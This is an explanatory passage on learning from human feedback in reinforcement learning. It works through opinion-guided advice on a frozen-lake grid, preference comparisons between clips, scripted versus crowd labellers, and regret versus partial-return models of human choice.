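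An agent that estimates each adviser's accuracy, like the one by Erskine and colleagues, can learn from such a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), the agent estimated accuracy by comparing the advisers' labels with what it had learned from the game's own reward. Simulated advisers who were right 20% of the time helped it about as much as those who were right 80% of the time. But the agent needs some experience of its own to make this estimate, so at the start of training it can't tell an adviser who is usually wrong from a good one. Without a programmed reward, it would need some other way to check the labels.

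The same calculation makes the realistic judge's results harder to explain. The 117 judgements in the agent's memory carried about 0.08 bits in total, far too little for the agent to learn which pushes were correct. Perhaps the arbitrary bonuses made the car repeat some pushes instead of switching at random, which would help it build momentum. An adviser who judges by flipping a coin would be a good test of this explanation.

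Halving the recommender's accuracy, from the realistic level to the pessimistic one, cut the information in a recommendation among three pushes from 1.24 bits to 0.06. The students had only two keys, so each of their own recommendations carried about 0.71 bits.

### What two averages leave out

Each "realistic" adviser is an average of ten students, which goes against the principle of variation. These advisers also make mistakes at random, unlike the students. Bignold and colleagues found in the trial that the recommenders' errors were concentrated where the best push changes direction. An average accuracy of 95% could mean 100% in most states and 50% around the turning point, if a tenth of the advice falls there. An agent with a memory would then store wrong advice for about half the states around the turning point and no wrong advice elsewhere.

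This pattern may do less harm than random errors. The car is slowest when it turns round, so a push in the wrong direction takes away less energy then than it would at high speed. The simulated recommender could therefore make a real person's advice look worse than it is. In a task where the hardest decision is also the most important, such as whether to take the stairs, it would make the advice look better than it is.

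Delay matters for the same reason. An agent can make use of late judgements by crediting them to the previous push, but no similar adjustment can correct the simulated judge's random errors. Two judges who are both 48% accurate can therefore differ greatly in how much they could teach the agent.

The simulated judge was also less generous than the students. Because its accuracy was near 50% and it made errors in both directions, it gave "right" about half the time whatever the car did. The students did so 66% of the time on average, and the most generous student gave only praise. Each comment from that student cancelled the point the car lost for taking a step, so the car no longer lost points by taking more steps.

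The simulations' biggest omission is probably that people stop giving advice. The simulated advisers kept the same availability for apparently 500 episodes. Each student took part in one episode and could leave when the car seemed to have learned or when they got tired. Bignold and colleagues report that students gave advice on 9.15 steps on average. At the measured rates, that is about 25 steps of driving, whereas a perfectly advised car needs about 108 to finish an episode. Either most students stopped long before the car reached the top, or the figure is wrong. If it is right, the agent stored about 28 times as many recommendations (255) as one student gave, but a student could easily provide two rules.

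A stricter test of a simulated adviser is to compare its decisions with a person's at each moment. Zhou and colleagues did this for the language model that plays the user in their experiments, using 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with coding agents. The researchers had corrected the agent in 357 of these moments, and the simulated user spoke up in 95% of them. In the other 433, the researchers had let the agent carry on, and the simulated user stayed silent in 94%. But when the researchers had made a correction, the simulated user's feedback matched the preference behind it only 67% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, an agent that turns corrections into lasting rules would learn the wrong rule or miss the right one. Because the test included only AI researchers, it isn't known how well the simulated user would match a non-expert.

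## Advice on a small part of the map, with the adviser's doubt stated

Besides stating rules, a person can save effort by advising on only a few important states. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had an adviser mark some cells of a map as good or bad before the agent started training, with a number for how doubtful each mark was. The doubt can differ from cell to cell, whereas Advise, in the Pac-Man experiments, used one estimate of accuracy for everything an adviser said.

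### Crossing a frozen lake

The agent has to move one cell at a time from the top-left corner of a grid to the goal in the bottom-right corner, avoiding holes in the ice. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The experiments used a 12-by-12 grid in which about a fifth of the cells were holes. Each agent made 10,000 attempts, so its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal.

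The adviser types a list of cells, each with a value from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). All the advice comes before training, so nobody has to react within half a second. The adviser rates only places, and the system works out which moves lead there, so a rating on one cell changes the probability of stepping into it from each of its neighbours.

### From a mark to a changed policy

The system turns each mark into an "opinion" in subjective logic, an extension of probability theory. An opinion about a statement, here that a move is a good one, consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

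- b, the belief that the statement is true
- d, the disbelief
- u, the uncertainty, or how much the adviser doesn't know
- a, the base rate, which is the probability to assume without any evidence

The first three add up to 1. With four possible moves, the base rate is 1/4. An opinion converts to a probability by sharing out the uncertainty according to the base rate:

P = b + a × u

For the jth value on a scale of n values, the belief is

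b = (j − 1)/(n − 1) × (1 − u)

and the disbelief is whatever remains.

Suppose the adviser marks a hole as −2 with u = 0.5. Because −2 is the lowest of the five values, b = 0 and d = 0.5. On its own, the opinion converts to a probability of 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The system then combines the opinion with the agent's policy. An untrained agent in a neighbouring cell steps into the hole with a probability of 0.25. As an opinion, this has a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.75 and no uncertainty. Dagenais and David use a fusion rule meant for parties who have made up their minds and won't compromise. With subscript 1 for the adviser and 2 for the policy, it gives

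harmony = b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂ = 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.125

conflict = b₁d₂ + b₂d₁ = 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

new belief = harmony ÷ (1 − conflict) = 0.125 ÷ 0.875 = 0.143

The new uncertainty, u₁u₂ ÷ (1 − conflict), is zero, so the new probability is also 0.143. The probabilities of the four moves now add up to 0.893. After rescaling, the agent steps into the hole 16% of the time and makes each of the other moves 28% of the time.

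Because the policy has no uncertainty of its own, the calculation reduces to multiplying the odds of the move by (1 − d)/(1 − b). Here that factor is 0.5, so the odds fall from 1:3 to 1:6.

The shortcut shows that much of the detail in an opinion, including the base rate, has no effect on the agent. A value of −1 with u = 0.2 gives the same factor, 0.5, as a value of −2 with u = 0.5. Dagenais and David chose subjective logic partly because it separates "I don't know" from "the chances are even", which a single probability can't do. But "I don't know" and "the chances are even" both give a factor of 1, so neither changes the policy.

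### Fourteen marks against a full map

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, applied the method to software engineering. Engineers often describe a system in a formal model and change that model with rules called model transformations. Repairing a faulty model can take a long chain of these rules, and the agent tries to find a good chain. They still tested the method on the frozen lake, with the lake written as a software model and each move as a transformation.

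An oracle marked either every cell or only the holes and the goal, which make up about 20% of the map. A person marked either 14 of the 144 cells (about 10%) or seven (about 5%). The experimenters trained agents on each set of marks at five levels of doubt, with 30 runs for each combination. The second column below shows the result of applying the fusion rule to an untrained agent standing beside one marked hole. The other columns show the average number of successful attempts out of 10,000.

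| u | Chance of stepping into a marked hole | Oracle, all cells | Oracle, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 13.6% | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 18.2% | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 21.9% | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

An agent without advice averaged 698 successes. When the advisers stated no doubt, 14 marks from a person helped almost as much as 144 from the oracle. The two advised agents' scores are close partly because the maximum is 10,000. The agent advised by the person failed 232 times and the one advised by the oracle failed 100 times, compared with about 9,300 failures for the agent without advice.

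The advantage shrinks quickly as u rises. With 14 marks, the advised agent's lead over the unadvised agent falls from about 9,070 successes at u = 0 to 5,420 at u = 0.4 and 430 at u = 0.8. Small risks of falling add up over many moves. An untrained agent that makes ten moves from cells beside a marked hole avoids falling 45% of the time at u = 0.2, 23% at u = 0.4 and 8% at u = 0.8, compared with 6% without advice.

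The middle rows of the table are approximate. In the 2024 experiment, which used the same learning settings, the oracle that marked every cell scored 2,752 at u = 0.6, not 5,094. The person with 14 marks slightly beat that oracle at u = 0.2 in 2024 but trailed it by more than 1,100 in 2025.

Dagenais and David report that from u = 0.6 upwards, the advised agents' leads over the unadvised one are not statistically significant. If they compared the 30 final scores on each side, this can't be right for the full oracle's 5,094 successes. Every score lies between 0 and 10,000, so the gap is more than four standard errors whatever the individual scores were.

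They also suggest that doubtful advisers should give less advice, because the difference between 14 and seven marks was not significant at high u. The oracle's results point the other way, since at u = 0.6 marking every cell led to more than twice as many successes as marking only the holes and the goal. An adviser who is right has more reason to give many marks when each one has little effect.

### Why so few marks were enough

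Without advice, the agent's main problem is reaching the goal for the first time. An agent that always moved at random averaged 0.033 successes per run, or one in 300,000 attempts. A learning agent also starts by moving at random and, like the delivery robot, has to find the goal by chance before it can learn anything. Its average of 698 therefore probably comes from a few runs in which it found the goal and many in which it learned nothing.

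Advice only has to make that first success likely, because the agent can then learn from its own reward. If the adviser marks every hole with no doubt (u = 0), the agent never steps into one and can wander until it finds the goal or reaches the limit of 100 moves. This explains why the oracle did as well when it advised on only the holes and the goal as when it advised on the whole map. Many of its other marks had no effect, because it gave a mark of 0 to any safe cell with exactly one hole next to it, and a mark of 0 never changes the policy. Those cells made up about a third of the map in 2024.

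A person can also choose which cells to mark. The shortest route across the 2024 map takes 22 moves, and many holes are far from any sensible route. The oracle marks every hole, and it rates each safe cell by counting the holes around it, without considering where the cell leads. Dagenais and David explain the method with a four-by-four map in which a narrow passage between two holes leads towards the goal. They suggest that a person might recommend the passage, but the oracle's rule would give it −1.

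These advantages depend on a map small enough to take in at a glance. An engineer repairing a software model can't review every version the model might pass through, and may not know which versions matter until the agent reaches them.

### Doubt without mistakes

The oracle and the person both had full information about the map. The experimenters chose the level of doubt, u, gave every mark in a run the same u, and reused the same marks at each level. High u in these experiments therefore means correct advice that the agent gives little weight to, whereas advice from someone who is actually in doubt usually contains mistakes.

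A −2 mark multiplies the odds of a move by u. By Bayes' rule, this is the right response to an adviser whose accuracy is 1/(1 + u), so an honest adviser would be right about 83% of the time at u = 0.2 and 56% at u = 0.8. The finding that even uncertain advice helps comes from advisers who were never wrong, so it may not hold for people who have good reason to be unsure.

An adviser who is certain but wrong could do more damage. On the 2024 map, there is a hole to the left of the goal, so the agent can enter the goal only from the cell above. If an adviser marked that cell as a hole with complete certainty (u = 0), the fusion rule would set the probability of entering it to zero, and the agent would never reach the goal. The experiments didn't include any such mistakes.

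No one has tested whether people can report their own doubt accurately enough for this method. Dagenais and David expect people to find it hard to quantify their doubt, and recommend calculating u from the distance between the adviser and the cell. Using distance makes sense for someone looking out over a lake, but a porter may know the stairs two floors down better than the cupboard next door.

The adviser in the 2025 experiment was one of the two authors and knew how the algorithm would use each mark. In the 2024 paper, both authors acknowledge that they had tried advising strategies beforehand, which may have influenced the results. Repeating each setting 30 times shows how much the results vary with the agent's luck, but not with the adviser. A non-expert might choose very different cells, and with only seven marks, a poor choice could matter a lot.

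### Two advisers who each know part of the map

*Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (David and Dagenais, 2026) extended the 2025 study with pairs of advisers. Both authors took part, each playing someone who knew only part of the map. Doubt now varied by cell, rising from 0 in the adviser's own corner to 1 in the opposite corner.

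| Position of the two advisers | 10% of cells each | 5% of cells each |
|---|---|---|
| At the start and the goal ("sequential") | 8,078 | 5,037 |
| In the other two corners ("parallel") | 5,429 | 4,131 |

All four pairs did far better than no advice. The best pair came close to a single adviser who marked 10% of the cells with u = 0.2, although the pair could make twice as many marks.

David and Dagenais conclude that two advisers help more when one guides the agent through the first part of a problem and then hands over to the other than when both guide it throughout. But all the advice was given before training, so "sequential" refers only to the advisers' positions. Those positions can explain the difference. Opposite corners are 22 moves apart, and every cell on the diagonal from start to goal is 11 moves from each of the parallel advisers, so their doubt there is always 0.5. With advisers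 at the start and the goal, the nearer one's doubt is 0 at each end of the diagonal and never reaches 0.5. The agent therefore gets its most certain advice at the beginning of every attempt and just before the reward.

When two advisers mark the same cell, the system multiplies their effects on the odds. Two people who each give a hole −2 with u = 0.5 count as much as one person with u = 0.25. This is reasonable if they learned about the hole separately, but if one heard about it from the other, the agent will give their advice too much weight.

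## Choosing between two clips: contractors, a crowd and scripted labellers

Someone who compares two clips of an agent's behaviour only has to see which attempt went better, whereas an adviser who marks cells on a map has to know beforehand which places matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents that never received the reward programmed into their tasks. Most researchers who have built on the method replace the person with a script that picks whichever clip earned more of the programmed reward. In 2024, a team at Apple compared this script with a crowd of 2,033 people. Agents trained on the crowd's labels did better at first, but those trained on the script's labels did better in the end.

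### From a choice to a reward

The reward model is a neural network that gives each step of a clip a number. The sum of those numbers is the clip's total, R. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, turns the totals of clips A and B into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely the stronger one is to win.

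Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For one pair, it is

loss = −μ(A) × ln P(A preferred) − μ(B) × ln P(B preferred)

If the person chooses A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. If the person can't tell, the system leaves the pair out.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward model gives the landing clip a total of 1 and the canteen clip a total of 0. It then predicts a 73% chance that the porter will prefer the landing. The porter chooses the canteen, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. It would have been 0.31 if the porter had chosen the landing. To reduce the loss, training lowers the landing's total and raises the canteen's, both in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 0.63 and 0.37, and the predicted chance that the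 porter prefers the landing falls to 57%. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the totals, so the scores of other clips change too, which is why a few hundred labels can influence millions of steps.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. If the two clips' totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice then never rises above 95%, and one slip adds at most about 3 to the loss.

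Three processes run at the same time. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward. The system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to label, and the reward model trains on those labels. To choose informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

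Labellers have to keep comparing clips throughout training, because an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies.

### A backflip and seven Atari games

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. A reward function for a backflip would be hard to write, but the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which the paper's authors made in less than an hour.

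For most of the other tests, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who didn't know the algorithm. They read a short description of each task and compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds over each pair. The researchers also trained agents with an oracle that always preferred the clip with more programmed reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels usually ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's labels to equally efficient. People did better than the oracle on one task with a four-legged robot, apparently because they were instructed to prefer robots that were standing upright.

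The Atari games needed more labels. On most of the seven games, agents trained on 5,500 labels from contractors did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 from the oracle, or slightly worse. Their results often resembled those from 3,300 oracle labels, 40% fewer, so a human label was worth about 0.6 of an oracle label. Random errors in about 8% of the human labels could account for this. By the formula used for the Mountain Car judges, 1 − H(c), a choice between two options carries 0.6 bits if it is right 92% of the time.

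Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace. Pace matters because the agent keeps changing. If a contractor labels 1,000 pairs in one sitting and then takes a break, most of the labels describe the agent's behaviour during that sitting.

On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers think short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than those trained by the oracle or on the programmed reward. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. If one clip shows it catching up with a car and the other falling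 behind, the oracle rates them equal because neither contains a reward, while a person prefers the first.

Each human result comes from a single training run, whereas the oracle's curves average three runs for the games and five for the robots. The failure on Qbert could therefore be partly bad luck. The amount of labelling and its cost are more certain. The contractors' clips covered at most 275,000 of an agent's 50 million steps, or about half a percent. At the US minimum wage, about five hours of labelling cost $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

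### Faults written into a script

An oracle never makes a mistake, hesitates or skips a confusing pair. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced scripted teachers to test whether algorithms could cope with these behaviours. Each teacher is the oracle with one fault or habit added.

| Teacher | What the script does | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward | A perfectly rational person |
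| Stoc | Chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities | Wavering when two clips are close |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers | Accidental key presses |
| Skip | Rejects a pair if neither clip earns enough reward | Refusing to choose between two failures |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Seeing no real difference |
| Myopic | Multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for every step that follows it | Remembering mainly the end of the clip |

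Stoc and Mistake both sometimes pick the worse clip, but only Stoc's error rate depends on how far apart the clips' rewards are. If two clips earn 10 and 9, Stoc picks the worse one 27% of the time. If they earn 10 and 0, it does so less than once in 20,000 choices. Mistake picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases.

Lee and colleagues trained two preference-learning algorithms with these teachers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms worked fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. The loss function may explain why a tie can help. If two clips earn 5.01 and 5.00, the oracle labels the first as better, and training keeps pushing the reward model's predicted totals apart. Labelling them a tie pulls the predicted totals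 together, which is closer to the truth.

*B-Pref* became a standard source of artificial noise, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still follows its scheme, altering 16% or 28% of a scripted labeller's answers. But the table omits many human faults. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists tiredness, distraction, misunderstandings of the task and an uneven pace among the things that synthetic feedback can miss. All six teachers also start from the programmed reward, so the porter's objection to the stairs would again count as a mistake.

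### Fifty votes on every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), the Apple team of Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested the oracle by training a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one set of agents on labels from people, another on labels from the oracle and a third directly on the programmed reward.

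Labelling took place in ten rounds, from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could prefer either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers threw out pairs that most people couldn't judge, at most 27 in a round, and drew 100 of the rest at random to train the reward model. Each agent therefore learned from 1,000 labels, as many as the oracle gave. Afterwards the agents trained without new labels until step 500,000.

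The labellers came from 46 countries and gave 138 judgements each on average, about 280,000 in total. They were paid for each pair and could stop whenever they liked. Because the platform kept them anonymous, nobody knows how many had training in machine learning, though most people in a crowd this size probably had none.

Each score below is the programmed reward an agent collected, divided by what another agent, trained directly on that reward, collected at the same stage.

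| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average from step 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison between people and the oracle, because both judged exactly the same clips. Until then the agents had explored without any information about the task, so the researchers could use one set of clips for all three tasks. After that, each agent's behaviour depended on the labels it had received, so people and the oracle no longer saw the same clips.

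The crowd's labels led early, but averaged over all ten rounds, the two kinds of label gave almost identical results. The published first-round scores also have no margins of error, and the scores for running mean little that early because running takes a long time to learn. An agent that scores 1.01 has probably only matched another beginner.

The evidence for the oracle's later lead is stronger. Over ten training runs per condition, the scores for standing were 0.96 with the oracle and 0.61 without it, each with a spread of only 0.03.

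### Why people helped most at the start

In the first round, most clips show a walker flailing on the ground. Metcalf and colleagues found that the oracle never labelled a pair as a tie, while the crowd sometimes did and had only a weak preference about most pairs. They think this difference is why the crowd's labels worked better. If two walkers lie on their backs and one has its torso slightly higher, the oracle's label favours that one as strongly as it would favour a standing walker over a fallen one. People call such a pair a tie and state a preference only when they can see a difference.

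This agrees with the results for the Equal teacher in *B-Pref*. An oracle that declared ties would test the explanation directly, but Metcalf and colleagues used only the ordinary oracle.

Later, people had to choose between two walkers that were both doing reasonably well. The researchers conclude that the crowd could no longer tell which was closer to the goal, so its reward model lacked the finer distinctions the agent needed after labelling ended. This explanation fits the walking results, where the crowd agreed with the oracle less often in the last two rounds. It fits the standing results badly, because agreement rose slightly in the late rounds even though the crowd's agents fell furthest behind on that task.

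People also agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people had been unable to see any difference between the clips, they would have agreed less over time.

Perhaps people were satisfied too early. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the programmed reward for this walker, and its standing term is

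(3 × height term + upright term) ÷ 4

The height term is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres up and drops quickly below that height, to 0.56 at 0.9 metres. A walker that stands steadily at 0.9 metres with bent knees and a perfectly upright torso earns (3 × 0.56 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.67. Someone asked whether it is standing would say yes, and might not prefer a taller walker. The crowd's agents levelled off at about 0.61, so a crouch like this could explain the gap, although other postures would give the same score.

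### Why agreement with the oracle predicted so little

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running had the lowest agreement and the smallest difference in performance, but this is weak evidence of a pattern because there were only three tasks and the running score is hard to interpret. Still, agents can learn from a crowd that disagrees with the oracle on at least a quarter of the pairs.

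Part of the mismatch comes from how agreement is counted. The oracle never declares a tie, so every tie from the crowd counts as a disagreement. The figure also gives all pairs equal weight. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs are close and 40 are obvious. A labeller who matches the oracle on all the obvious pairs and half the close ones scores 70%, and so does one who matches it on all the close pairs but only ten of the obvious ones. Only the first labeller's answers would train a useful reward model, because the second usually prefers the clearly worse clip, such as one where the agent falls over instead of standing up.

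Random errors fall on obvious and close pairs alike, so they do more harm than you'd expect from their number. Cao and colleagues used a scripted teacher that reversed some of its answers to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. A standard preference-learning algorithm succeeded only 16% of the time with 10% of labels reversed, and 2% of the time with 15% reversed. An agent trained on the programmed reward always succeeded. The task and the algorithm differ from those in the walker experiment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the crowd's disagreements with the oracle evidently weren't random in this way.

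Agreement among people was not a reliable guide either. Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Dropping contested labels made agents worse at standing and walking here than a random selection did, although it is a common way to clean data. The pairs that nearly everybody agrees on are probably the easiest ones, such as an upright walker next to one on its back. A reward model trained only on those learns little about the cases in between. The least and most contested pairs seem to be useful together.

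### Labels that contradict the reward

Newer studies with people have also found frequent disagreement but similar results. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, and showed them each clip's total reward to help with pairs that were hard to tell apart. In one type of comparison, which the researchers use as an illustration, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total. The researchers explain that behaviour can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect.

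The volunteers gave only 400 labels, too few for the standard algorithm. The researchers' own method did better because it started with a rough reward for moving the hand towards the window and used the labels to correct that reward. They measured success by whether the window opened, so an agent was not penalised if people had preferred an elegant movement to a high-scoring one.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, compared people with a script on a task that did not involve comparing pairs of clips. The labeller watched a dot move around a circular room and said which of four target regions it had travelled to, if any. People and the script disagreed on 30% of the labels, yet the agents learned similar sets of movements from both. Some of the disagreement arose because the script chose its labels partly at random,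 but the researchers emphasised disagreement at the edges of the regions. If the dot stopped just outside a region, the script rejected the movement, while people often accepted it.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* replaced comparisons with ratings. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. The newer method, R4, avoids this problem by using only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's totals and penalises the squared difference between those ranks and the person's ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. Ratings can also show that two clips are both terrible, which a comparison can't.

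Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. They could choose their own rating scales, which had between 4 and 12 classes. The researchers trained each reward model on 100 ratings from one person. Agents trained using simulated ratings performed only slightly better than those trained using people's ratings. The session took about an hour, and participants reported a low workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

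The participants had guidance on what counted as good behaviour. For the hopping robot, for example, several hops in a row were better than one, and one was better than standing briefly and falling over. This guidance brings people's ratings closer to the programmed reward, which probably helped to keep the gap small.

Most of these people were experts. Six of the eight raters named machine learning, reinforcement learning or artificial intelligence as their field, and Hussonnois and colleagues did the human labelling in their study themselves. Such choices are typical of the studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed.

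*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used labellers closer to the intended users, four people from outside robotics, who compared clips of a robot arm doing four tasks. On every task, agents trained on their labels scored within 2 points of agents trained on scripted labels, with scores between 56 and 86. On two walking datasets that people had labelled in earlier research, agents trained on the human labels scored 7 and 17 points lower than those trained on scripted labels. People may find it easier to judge whether a drawer is open than whether a two-legged robot is walking well.

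### Whose error is it?

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the highest disagreement between human labels and the programmed reward. In two sets of comparisons for a simulated robot hand that handles a pen, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the reward. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy. In a test of the effect of noise on a different task, performance dropped as the share of randomly reversed labels approached 50%.

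That experiment shows the effect of random errors, but not that the labellers made them. Coin tosses would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, so a figure of 60% suggests either chance or a different idea of good pen handling. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that domain experts following specific criteria labelled a widely used collection for the same kind of task, with 100 pairs in each pen dataset. If these are the same labels, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a sample of 100, 60% is only two standard errors above 50%, so the labels may be unrelated to the reward or slightly opposed to it. Either way, the experts' criteria and the reward seem to measure different things.

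The programmed reward can depend on things that people can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a contractor watching a clip can't judge the force in a joint. If they had kept the penalty, any label that ignored the forces could have counted as a mistake.

A reward can also fail to describe the task it is named after. The walker's reward for walking increases with speed up to one metre per second and then stays level, so an agent loses nothing by going faster. The contractors' instructions, which Metcalf and colleagues reused for their crowd, put moving to the right first and the robot's height second, so they don't rule out running either. In the published example of walking learned from the crowd, the robot is running, since both of its feet leave the ground. This counts as good walking under the programmed reward, so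 a labeller who correctly judged it a worse example of walking than a slow, steady walk would have been wrong according to the oracle.

Researchers can separate errors from differences in standards by asking about the same pair more than once. If one person gives opposite answers, at least one answer doesn't reflect a stable preference. If many people judge the pair, their independent mistakes tend to cancel out. For example, if each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing the clip that people would prefer on reflection, a majority of 50 people will choose it more than 90% of the time. Careless clicking is therefore unlikely to explain a clear majority against the programmed reward, though people can still share a misunderstanding or miss the same detail.

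Even experts are an imperfect standard. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language study in which researchers agreed with hired labellers on 46% of summarisation judgements. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

Most of these experiments score the finished agent by the programmed reward, which is also the rule that the oracle follows, so an agent that satisfies people in some other way can only lose points. The scores show whether people can convey a goal that somebody has already written down, which is useful for comparing algorithms. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, point out that unsolved real-world problems have no simulated teacher. The walker experiment lacks a comparison in which people watch the finished agents, some trained by the crowd and some by the oracle, and judge which ones stand and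 walk better. This would take little effort compared with the 280,000 judgements already made.

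## Instructing the labeller instead of changing the algorithm

People's labels can also disagree with the programmed reward because the algorithm uses the wrong formula for how people choose. The usual remedy is a better formula, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the formulas and tried to change how people choose. Instructions alone can affect labels, as they did in the Pac-Man study when volunteers learned that silence would count as approval.

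### Two ways to score a clip

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Researchers call this total the partial return, because a clip covers only part of an attempt:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The main alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a predictable result,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

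Here V*(start) is the most reward any policy could collect from the clip's first state onwards, and V*(end) is the most it could still collect after the clip. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two clips into the probability that the labeller prefers one of them. One model gives the higher probability to the clip with the higher partial return, and the other to the clip with the lower regret.

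Suppose a van is five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and arriving adds 50, so the van can score at most 50 − 5 = 45 from here. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last one. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
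| Biggest possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 40 = 5 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose clip A 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose clip B more than 99% of the time.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that regret fits people's choices better than partial return does, and suggested nudging people to follow it more closely. Partial return remains popular because it is easier to learn from. An algorithm that assumes regret must recompute the best possible behaviour whenever its estimate of the reward changes.

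### Numbers, training and a new question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to influence labellers, all using a van-driving task like the one above. Participants first learned the points for roads, coins, roadblocks and the destination, and practised driving. They then compared clips from a new map, each up to three moves long.

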